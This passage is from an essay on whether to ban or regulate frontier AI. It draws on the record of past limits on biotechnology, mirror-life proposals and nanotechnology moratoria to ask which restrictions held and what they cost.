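Supporters of a ban suspect that the companies will end up writing the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft. This shows that a company tried to influence the law, but not that it succeeded. The bills that legislators published afterwards were stronger than the draft.

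The White House accord is more open to the charge of capture, because the companies choose their own auditors. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' products. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for mandatory audits and for standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Evaluators employed by the government, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid this particular conflict. A ban is also open to capture, because forbidding anyone to train a more capable model would protect the companies that already own the best ones from new competitors.

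A better-supported complaint about targeted regulation is that it takes too long. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at once, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. A worldwide ban would hardly arrive sooner, since it would need national laws as well as a treaty. But once in place, a simple prohibition would need less revision than regulation, because a regulator has to rewrite its tests for each new generation of models.

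### Too permissive or too strict

A licence can also make a dangerous product look respectable. Once a model has passed an official test, its developer can point to the certificate, and the officials who approved it may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Weak national rules do more damage if they replace stronger local ones. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, a change in the critics' favour. Liability also helps, provided that official approval does not excuse a developer from paying for harm.

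Supporters of free development fear that targeted rules will grow until they amount to a ban. This may already have happened in the European Union, where no company has yet won approval to use modified microbes commercially in the open, according to the campaign against their release. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. They welcome this possibility, but a developer who supported the bill as a moderate alternative to prohibition might object.

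Legislators can reduce the danger by stating what evidence is needed for approval and how soon the regulator must decide. Drug companies work under such rules and know what a successful trial looks like. For the most capable AI systems, nobody yet knows which tests would show that a model is safe. An honest regulator might therefore refuse every application until researchers had devised such tests, which would in effect be a moratorium.

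## Limits on biotechnology: whether they held and what they cost

Biologists have already worked under moratoria, bans and long waits for approval, so there is a record of who obeyed these limits, what ended them and what people lost because of them.

### The pause on gene splicing

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. Two years later a simple method of splicing genes made similar experiments possible in many laboratories. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply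 inside bacteria.

They had no power to punish anyone, but Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere had complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar and agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions. Riskier work would need a better-sealed laboratory and a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into rules for its grant-holders in June 1976.

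The NIH's rules caused more trouble than the moratorium. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a carrier for genes before the NIH had approved it, and then destroyed the results. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where rat DNA contaminated its samples. Genentech synthesized the gene chemically, which the rules restricted much less, and was the first to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and within a few years diabetics could buy the insulin, so any delay to the medicine was short.

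Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident. Experiments of the kind Berg feared have since become routine without causing an epidemic. His account of compliance covers only open science, and the Soviet germ weapons programme secretly took up gene splicing in the same decade.

### Human cloning

The announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997 led many governments to forbid reproductive cloning, which means making a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a worldwide treaty against it, and hardly any government disagreed with the aim. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to forbid cloning embryos for research as well. Countries that hoped for medical benefits from that research refused, and the talks failed to produce a treaty even against reproductive cloning. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a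 non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

National laws had a similar problem. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a workshop, summarises a talk by the legal scholar Alta Charo on lessons from earlier limits. She said that bans on cloning in the 1990s often defined cloning so badly that they also covered pure laboratory work. In the 1970s, some bans on research with fetal tissue had counted a fertilised egg as a fetus, and so stopped research on embryos too.

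No one has shown that a cloned human baby exists. A company called Clonaid announced one in 2002 but produced no evidence. The ban appears to have succeeded completely, though it has hardly been tested. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys from fetal cells in 2018, they used 21 surrogate mothers to produce two healthy babies. With cells from adults they used 42 surrogates, and the only two babies soon died. A doctor who wanted to clone a person would have to recruit dozens of women for a procedure that would probably fail, on behalf of customers who could usually have a child more easily.

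The bans that covered research prevented more potential benefits, because scientists had hoped to use cloned embryos to grow tissue matched to a patient. The loss shrank after 2006, when Japanese researchers found how to make cells very similar to embryonic ones from ordinary cells, but legislators could not have foreseen this.

### Heritable genome editing

Altering an embryo's genes is much easier than cloning one. The editing tool CRISPR, which biologists adopted widely after 2012, is cheap, and any fertility clinic can implant an embryo. Because the change would pass to later generations, an international summit in 2015 advised against using the technique in patients until there was a "societal consensus", but nobody defined what would count as one. Charo called this a veiled prohibition and concluded that a moratorium needs criteria for when to stop and when to resume. UNESCO's International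 Bioethics Committee was more direct, accepting genome editing for prevention, diagnosis and treatment provided that it made no changes to descendants (UN News, 2015).

In 2017 a committee that Charo co-chaired proposed strict regulation instead. The rules would have allowed only closely supervised trials against serious disease or disability, where there was no reasonable alternative. Some scientists complained that these conditions amounted to a ban.

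In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born in 2019. He tried to copy a natural mutation that protects some people, but neither twin received exactly that mutation, and doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. China's guidelines forbade the procedure but set no criminal penalty for it, so a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Several American scientists had known something about his plans. Charo thought that closer contact between national regulators, science academies and professional societies might have stopped him, but she added that the case also showed how hard it is to know what to watch for.

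He Jiankui was one determined scientist with access to a clinic, and an inspector would have had no obvious reason to visit. But the limit on heritable editing remained in place after he broke it. China made the implantation of edited embryos a crime in 2021. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans in 2019 but did not carry them out. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly allowed it.

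In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. A fixed term would address part of Charo's complaint, since everyone would know when it ended. But waiting ten years would not in itself make editing safe, and somebody would still have to decide in 2035 what evidence was good enough. Meanwhile, commercial interest is growing. In October 2025, the company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, though it promised not to use the technique unless research showed it was safe.

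The limit has blocked few benefits so far. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing would mainly help the few couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Charo also pointed out that people in the 1990s expected embryo testing to lead to widespread selection for trivial traits, and that the expense and discomfort of fertility treatment did much to prevent this. The same obstacles would slow a market in edited babies even if it were legal.

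### Pauses on gain-of-function research

In 2011 laboratories in the United States and the Netherlands each produced a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The virologist Michael Imperiale, who then sat on the government's biosecurity advisory board, told the National Academies workshop that American officials learned of the experiments only when the scientists submitted their papers for publication. The board first wanted to share the exact mutations only with people who needed them. After the scientists revised the papers, it recommended publishing both.

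Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work in January 2012, initially for 60 days, though the pause lasted a year. As with gene splicing, only a few laboratories were involved, their researchers all knew each other, and nobody is known to have broken the pause.

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause followed a series of incidents in which federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. It stopped about 20 projects, and the NIH later exempted roughly half of them. Laboratories with private or foreign money could continue such experiments.

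Researchers obeyed, but officials had to decide what the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH ruled that it did not cover a plan by the American group EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology to build hybrid bat coronaviruses. The NIH required the work to stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review by a new committee, which examined only a handful of projects over the next few years.

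It is hard to say whether the pause was worthwhile. Imperiale explained that an experiment may take decades to yield a benefit, and that estimates of the danger are very rough because laboratories may not report every accident. Neither supporters nor opponents can show that the pause prevented a pandemic or stopped a vaccine from being developed.

The executive order of May 2025 affected more research. It followed years of argument over whether COVID-19 had escaped from the Wuhan laboratory. Imperiale said there was no credible evidence that anyone had genetically modified the virus, but that the argument had erased the distinction between dangerous experiments and ordinary ones. The order set a 120-day deadline for a new policy, but the government took about 14 months. *Science* reported in July 2025 that the NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, a disease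 that kills more than a million people a year. Delaying that research could do real harm, and a narrower definition of dangerous research would have avoided much of it.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing products through the food chain. Other governments were also reluctant, and approvals had stopped the previous autumn. The EU never adopted a formal moratorium, but companies could not get decisions on their applications.

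The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the halt in 2003. The EU passed its labelling rules that year and approved a modified sweetcorn for import in May 2004, so the halt was over before the panel ruled in 2006. The panel objected mainly to procedure, finding that the EU had caused "undue delay" and that six countries had kept national bans without a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether the crops were safe, or whether the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law.

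The ruling changed little on European farms. A 2015 EU law lets each country ban a modified crop for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy, and more than a dozen did so. Farmers in the EU grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Europe still imports huge quantities of modified soya for animal feed, so the limit largely kept modified crops out of its fields but not out of its food chain. Meanwhile, farmers in North and South America planted them on a vast scale.

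Europeans had plenty to eat without the crops, so the most obvious losses were commercial. American officials estimated that their farmers lost about $300 million a year in maize sales, and seed companies moved research abroad. The effects on poorer countries were potentially worse. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize during a severe food shortage, partly because it feared that modified grain would get into its fields and reduce its sales to Europe. The halt brought little detectable gain in safety. A 2016 review by the American science academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than other foods. In December 2025 European negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the strictest rules.

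### Golden Rice and the price of delay

Opponents of precaution most often cite Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to make beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and children who lack this vitamin can go blind or die of common infections. Swiss and German scientists announced the rice in 2000, but by 2014 no country had approved it for farming.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. They based this on earlier research into how much death and disability the rice could prevent there, and assumed that it could have been available from the early 2000s.

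Wesseler and Zilberman then asked what could make such a delay rational. A government may sensibly wait if approval is hard to reverse and better information may arrive. Immediate approval is then the better choice only if its benefits exceed its costs by some margin. They worked backwards from the decision to wait and found that the government must have behaved as if Golden Rice would impose costs of at least $199 million a year. They took this as a measure of the opponents' political influence. The figure is inferred from the delay and does not show whether the rice would have done any damage.

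The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed the starting assumption, arguing that the rice was not ready. The original version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much better one appeared only in 2005. Activists destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but the International Rice Research Institute reported the next year that its test plants yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. In 2017 Indian researchers found that in one line the inserted genes had disrupted one of the plant's own genes, which stunted its growth. The Philippines had already cut vitamin A deficiency among young children from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008 by other means, such as supplements.

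The rice's supporters reply that regulation was one reason it was not ready. Each genetic insertion needed its own expensive safety file, so breeders had to commit early to one or two and start again if those failed. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the delay it explains. If opposition and regulation accounted for two of the ten years, the loss on Wesseler and Zilberman's figures would be about 280,000 life-years. That would still be a terrible loss to accept in order to avoid a harm that nobody has demonstrated, although the estimate also assumes that Indian families would have bought and eaten yellow rice.

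The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in July 2021, and farmers began to harvest it the next year. After Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others went to court, the Court of Appeals revoked the permits in April 2024 and stopped commercial planting until the government could show that the rice was safe. Under Philippine court rules, judges must apply the precautionary principle when a causal link lacks full scientific certainty, and must give people's right to a healthy environment "the benefit of the doubt". This is close to the Wingspread version of the principle. The rules don't require judges to give the same benefit to children who lack vitamin A, and this is the kind of one-sidedness Sunstein criticized. By 2024 the delay could no longer be explained by the rice not being ready, so the ruling is better evidence of the harm precaution can do than the decade before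 it.

### Why some limits held

The 1974 limits on gene splicing and the limits on cloning babies held best. Each covered a small set of experiments, few teams had the skill to break them, and scientists who obeyed had plenty of other work to do. Heritable editing was also narrowly defined and offered few patients anything they could not get another way, but thousands of laboratories and clinics could attempt it, and one did. Europe's halt had none of these advantages, since it covered a whole branch of farming and anyone with a field outside Europe could plant the crops at a profit.

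It also seems to help if scientists know how a limit will end. They could tolerate the first pause on gene splicing because it was due to end with a conference, whereas the condition of "societal consensus" set in 2015 gave them nothing to work towards.

These cases are few, and the favourable features tend to occur together, so nobody can tell from them which feature matters most. The cases are also far from a random sample, because people remember dramatic episodes, successful secret breaches would be missing from the record, and governments and scientists may adopt limits mainly where compliance is easy. Cloning a baby would not have brought anyone military victory or great wealth, so the success of that ban is weak evidence about whether a ban would hold for a technology that might bring either.

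### Why a mirror bacterium might be hard to stop

A ban on mirror life would share most features of the limits that held. It would also be the first to forbid an organism before anyone could make it.

Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules. Nearly all of those molecules are handed, meaning that they differ from their mirror images, so a mirror bacterium, which would be built from the mirror-image forms, would probably fail to trigger the body's first immune response (Cooper and Sweere, 2026, *Microbial Primer*). The body can in principle make antibodies against almost any shape, but it normally does so only after that first response and after immune cells have cut up the invader's proteins and displayed the pieces. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting and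 did not reliably trigger antibody production.

A mirror bacterium would lack the specialised tools that ordinary germs use to invade tissue, because those tools fit natural molecules, but it might not need them. Bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If the body did not clear mirror bacteria, their numbers alone could do harm. Cooper and Sweere compare this with rare inherited disorders that disable a single part of the immune system. Two of these disorders kill at least 40 per cent of patients despite aggressive treatment, and a mirror infection would probably evade more of the immune system than either does.

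Viruses called phages are the most common cause of death among bacteria outdoors. A phage might attach to a mirror bacterium, but the bacterium could not use the phage's genes. Single-celled predators might swallow the bacterium but be unable to digest it. The bacterium would also have trouble feeding, since most natural sugars would have the wrong handedness for it. However, ordinary *E. coli* can live on tiny amounts of nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. A mirror version might divide slowly and still spread, because its population would grow as long as cells divided faster than they died.

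Some of the evidence for persistence is suggestive at best. In one test, researchers could still detect a tag of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, whereas ordinary DNA lasted a day. This shows that the molecules resist decay, but not that a living cell would survive, since a cell can also dry out, freeze or starve.

Scientists once regarded this isolation as a safety feature. Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, recall that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis had imagined mirror life as a system for experiments and industry that could neither affect natural organisms nor catch their diseases. But the same resistance to infection would also protect a mirror bacterium that escaped.

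Engineers could make the first mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. This might prevent an accident, but Adamala and colleagues point out that once the bacteria existed, removing the safeguard would be comparatively easy. Mirror phages and resistant crops would not be a reliable remedy either, because nobody could distribute them across whole ecosystems.

### The warning and the responses to it

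Adamala and 37 other scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024. Some of them had hoped to build the bacteria themselves. They recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating them "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. That condition technically makes their proposal a moratorium. They asked for no new restrictions on mirror molecules used in medicine or on most research into building ordinary cells from scratch.

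*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders had supported related projects. Members of the campaign against mirror life have since stated in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating it has stopped. *The Doomsday Organism* (Zadeh) reports that by April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025 reached the same conclusion.

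For now, few organisations could build mirror bacteria in defiance of a ban. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce them sooner than the ten years or more that scientists generally expect. A state or a large company could pay that, but a terrorist group could hardly do so. But Church told *Harvard Magazine*, in a remark Zadeh quotes, that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from the published research. A ban could stop people from building the organism, but it is too late to give up the knowledge, which Joy would have wanted.

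International bodies have taken the warning seriously but recommended different responses. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which had opposed heritable editing, recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though Charo observed that nobody can enforce one. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and that it offers few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. The document recommends early oversight but does not call for a moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposes an international forum to define red lines well before anyone could cross them.

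The US National Academies held their workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the warning. Its participants did not try to reach a consensus, and their views of the threat varied widely. One thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Another wanted research to pause at clearly defined technical milestones while people weighed the evidence.

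Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland in February 2026 that he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not yet agreed at least to forgo work aimed directly at mirror life. His complaint is fair, because the remaining disagreement is mostly about earlier stages of research and need not delay a promise that almost nobody opposes.

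### Which preliminary research to stop

The most contested step is building a mirror ribosome. A ribosome builds a cell's proteins from genetic instructions, and is itself made of more than 50 proteins folded together with long strands of RNA. Nobody has yet made a synthetic ribosome, mirror or ordinary, that works well enough to run a cell.

The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Scientists already make proteins outside cells with a purified mixture of ribosomes, enzymes and other parts. If a mirror version of this mixture could copy all its components, someone might enclose it in a membrane and have something close to a living cell. Other participants suspected that large technical obstacles would remain.

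The same ribosome would be useful because chemists struggle to assemble long mirror proteins, and it could make them in a test tube. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes one speaker's hopes for mirror silk, mirror antibodies that the body's enzymes cannot break down, and roughly twice as many molecules to search for new drugs. The speaker presented these as advantages of mirror life itself, but many of them might need only a ribosome in a test tube. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if its makers never put it into a cell.

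Adamala and colleagues would set the limit at a later stage. They want to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, but they do not name the ribosome. Sebastian Oehm, one of their co-authors, told Ireland that a limit should be set well short of the final bad outcome, because otherwise even a small violation leaves the world at risk. Another proposal would legally limit the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell, allowing a few genes but nothing like a whole genome. This limit would be measurable, and Charo's examples of badly drafted cloning laws show why that matters.

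Lean and colleagues think oversight should begin much earlier. Drug developers already modify the RNA in vaccines so that it lasts longer and provokes less of an immune reaction. Lean and colleagues see these changes as small steps toward mirror life. They would monitor how long new genetic material persists and how well it evades the immune system, with staged reviews as those properties increase. But they accept that such RNA is vastly safer than mirror life because it cannot copy itself. A limit based on self-copying would be easier to defend than one based on persistence, because many of these medicines need to persist to work.

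The people best able to judge where to limit research often have something to lose from the limits. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would help others to create mirror bacteria. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate held at WHO, raises the opposite suspicion. It notes that much of the recent money for raising the alarm has come from philanthropies linked to "longtermism", the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. These interests don't settle who is right, but they are a good reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the answer. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis independently in 2025 and supported its main findings.

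### Doubts about the threat

Some biologists remain unconvinced. Ellington, despite his concern about the ribosome, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Cooper and Sweere agree that the shortage of suitable food would slow the bacteria down. They expect the absence of phages and predators to offset this, at least in some places, but no one has measured which effect would be larger.

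The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the immune system would be helpless. He told Ireland that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily, and that drug-resistant natural germs are the greater danger. Cooper and Sweere accept part of this. They write that two families of existing antibiotics should still work and that some immune defences do not depend on shape. White blood cells, for instance, can swallow even latex beads and attack what they swallow with corrosive chemicals.

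If these defences work side by side, the intact ones might partly make up for the others, but if each has to activate the next, one failure could disable the whole chain. Antibiotics also usually rely on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria, so patients without a working immune response can die even when the drug is effective. Cooper co-wrote the original warning and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, so they are hardly neutral, but they set out the exceptions to their argument in more detail than many of their critics do.

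Researchers can test much of this without making anything dangerous. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for experiments on how immune systems react to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Researchers can also study how well a mirror bacterium might feed on natural nutrients by testing the reverse case, growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients.

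If the results favoured Perrin, a ban on whole mirror bacteria would still have given up little. A ban on mirror ribosomes would be harder to justify, because it might have held back new drugs to prevent a danger that turned out to be manageable.

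## Nanotechnology: a moratorium that was refused

Biologists can test much of the case against mirror bacteria on existing molecules, but critics of nanotechnology could not test their claims about the danger that frightened people most, because nobody had built anything like it. They were also arguing about two different things, both called nanotechnology.

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Particles smaller than about 100 nanometres can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, partly because they have much more surface area for their weight. Titanium dioxide, for example, is an opaque white powder, but its nanoparticles are transparent, which makes them useful in sunscreen. Nanoscale materials are already sold as products, but molecular manufacturing, Drexler's proposal for building products atom by atom, is still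 hypothetical.

### Grey goo and its waste heat

The physicist Freeman Dyson was one of the first scientists to warn about self-copying machines, in a 1972 lecture quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The best-known warning came from Drexler in *Engines of Creation*. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this "grey goo", although the machines need not be grey or gooey.

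Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out how fast this could happen. His calculation, from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, goes roughly as follows:

1. The smallest machine able to digest living matter and copy itself would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to make a copy. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes.
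2. After time *t*, the machines' total mass is M₀e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the copying time. One machine weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and the carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Growing from one to the other takes 76 copying times, or about two hours.
3. The machines also have to spread. Carried by the wind from a single site, they would need about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker who released them at a million sites could reduce this to 40 minutes.
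4. Building each kilogram of machines would give off about 100 million joules of heat. On these figures the final doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If it took 100 seconds, the heat would be nearly 30,000 times as powerful as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and would burn the machines' food before they could eat it.
5. Keeping the warming down to 4°C, which Freitas thought climate monitoring would detect almost immediately, would stretch the process to about 20 months.

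Grey goo would therefore either destroy its own food or leave people time to respond. But this depends heavily on how much heat the machines waste. Drexler had calculated that an almost perfectly efficient machine might give off a thousand times less, and Freitas's figures then look very different:

| Average surface temperature | Final doubling, wasteful machines | Final doubling, near-perfect machines |
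|---|---|---|
| 12°C (a rise of 4°C) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas knew of no design that came close to such efficiency. He was less reassuring about airborne machines that would live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. They could blot out the sun two days after release, and the sky would go from a detectable 1 per cent dimming to full darkness in only about three and a half hours. He hoped that sensitive dust monitors would give an earlier warning. As a defence, he proposed that each of a million sites launch 88 kilograms of machines carrying fine nets. Early detection would be of little use unless somebody had already built those machines, and building them would also take very advanced nanotechnology.

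Freitas asked for an immediate international moratorium only on building machines that forage and copy themselves, and he wanted computer simulations to continue. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues, as More had, that attempts to block all research on molecular nanotechnology would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defences.

### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. He and Drexler argued about this in four letters, published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

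Smalley had two well-known objections. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, but its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space because they would be made of atoms themselves. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to one and not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours, and bring these molecules together in the right position. Enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without fingers.

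Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and so could never make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that the factory he had in mind would have no enzymes. Instead, tiny conveyors and computer-controlled arms would bring molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked would be "very, very short". He also accused Drexler of frightening children.

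Neither Drexler nor Smalley proved his case. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, so Smalley's objection applied only to machines that worked without water, and nobody knew how many reactions would work in those conditions. A self-copying machine that needed water would be much like an engineered microbe, and so a problem for biotechnology. Drexler had calculations but no working machine. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded in a review that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems could do, and it recommended experiments.

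Twenty years later, nobody has built Drexler's factory. Smalley would have expected this, but it doesn't prove him right, because no government has made the large, coordinated engineering effort that Drexler thought molecular manufacturing would need. Drexler had complained that American work on it was being held back by the belief that it was impossible.

### Factories that cannot escape

In 1986 Drexler warned that grey goo could come from a simple laboratory accident. But in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published in 2004, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that it would take a deliberate and difficult engineering project.

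They reasoned that a machine in the wild would have to find its own food, break it down, power itself and carry its own instructions. A factory would need none of these abilities. It could sit on a desk, with its arms fixed in place, and depend on people for purified chemicals, electricity and a computer program. It could still multiply output very quickly, because one factory could make the parts for a second, and the two could make the parts for two more. Production would stop if somebody cut off the chemicals. Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that manufacturing without self-copying machines would be simpler and more efficient. He thought talk of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues.

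If this is right, an accident is much less likely, because manufacturers would have no commercial reason to build a machine that could live in the wild. Someone could still build one as a weapon, and Phoenix and Drexler considered deliberate abuse a more serious danger than an accident. The lack of a commercial reason also means that a ban on free-living replicators would sacrifice very little, which supports Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

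The Foresight Guidelines, which Kurzweil used as his main example, came out of a 1999 workshop. Besides the rule he cited, they recommend that developers make replicating systems traceable and avoid designs that could evolve. They also suggest cheaper insurance for companies that comply. The guidelines are voluntary, and no developer has yet been in a position to break them.

### The ETC Group's moratorium

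The first prominent call for a halt, ETC Group's *No Small Matter!* (2002), was about materials rather than grey goo. It asked heads of state to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Researchers had told the US Environmental Protection Agency that year that nanoparticles were accumulating in the livers of laboratory animals and entering living cells. In early experiments by the immunologist Silvana Fiorito, cells reacted defensively to a larger particle of carbon but not to nanoscale carbon. Carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow fibres, were also long and needle-like, as asbestos fibres are.

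The ETC Group also had a good argument about regulation. American officials had decided that nanoscale titanium dioxide was a grade of an ingredient they had already approved, even though companies were selling nanomaterials because they behaved differently from the same substances in larger particles.

The demand soon grew. In *The Big Down* (2003), ETC Group said molecular manufacturing must not proceed, "even in the laboratory", until society had understood and assessed it. By April, in *Size Matters!* (2003), the group was asking governments for a moratorium on synthetic nanomaterials, both those made in laboratories and those on sale, because nobody had tested their effects on health and the environment. Hughes later described the demand as a halt to all nanotechnology research until the safety issues had been dealt with, a much broader demand than the original call, which would have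 let laboratories carry on.

People in the industry told Semiconductor Digest (2003) that *The Big Down* raised important questions but that its recommendations were misguided. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* pointed out that Pat Mooney, the group's director, wanted to delay nanotechnology even though he believed it might end hunger and disease. A technology can be both valuable and dangerous, so Mooney's position was consistent, but it implied that a long halt might do great harm.

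### The British answer

The British government asked the country's national academies of science and engineering, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to study the question. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), their July report, found "no case for the moratorium" on making nanomaterials in laboratories or for sale, provided that governments improved regulation and paid for research. It found no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, and none of the industry representatives the academies spoke to had mentioned them.

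They were much more worried about free nanoparticles, which can get into the lungs or the environment, than about particles fixed inside a product such as a tennis racket. They advised laboratories and factories to treat free particles as hazardous waste. They wanted regulators to treat the nanoscale form of a chemical as a new substance, and they wanted a scientific committee to approve nanoparticles before companies put them in consumer products.

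The academies also recommended a narrow moratorium, prohibiting the use of free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Campaigners at Corporate Watch (2004) read the advice on consumer products as in effect a moratorium on new products containing nanoparticles. This was a reasonable reading of that one recommendation, but the academies would have let research and most manufacturing continue.

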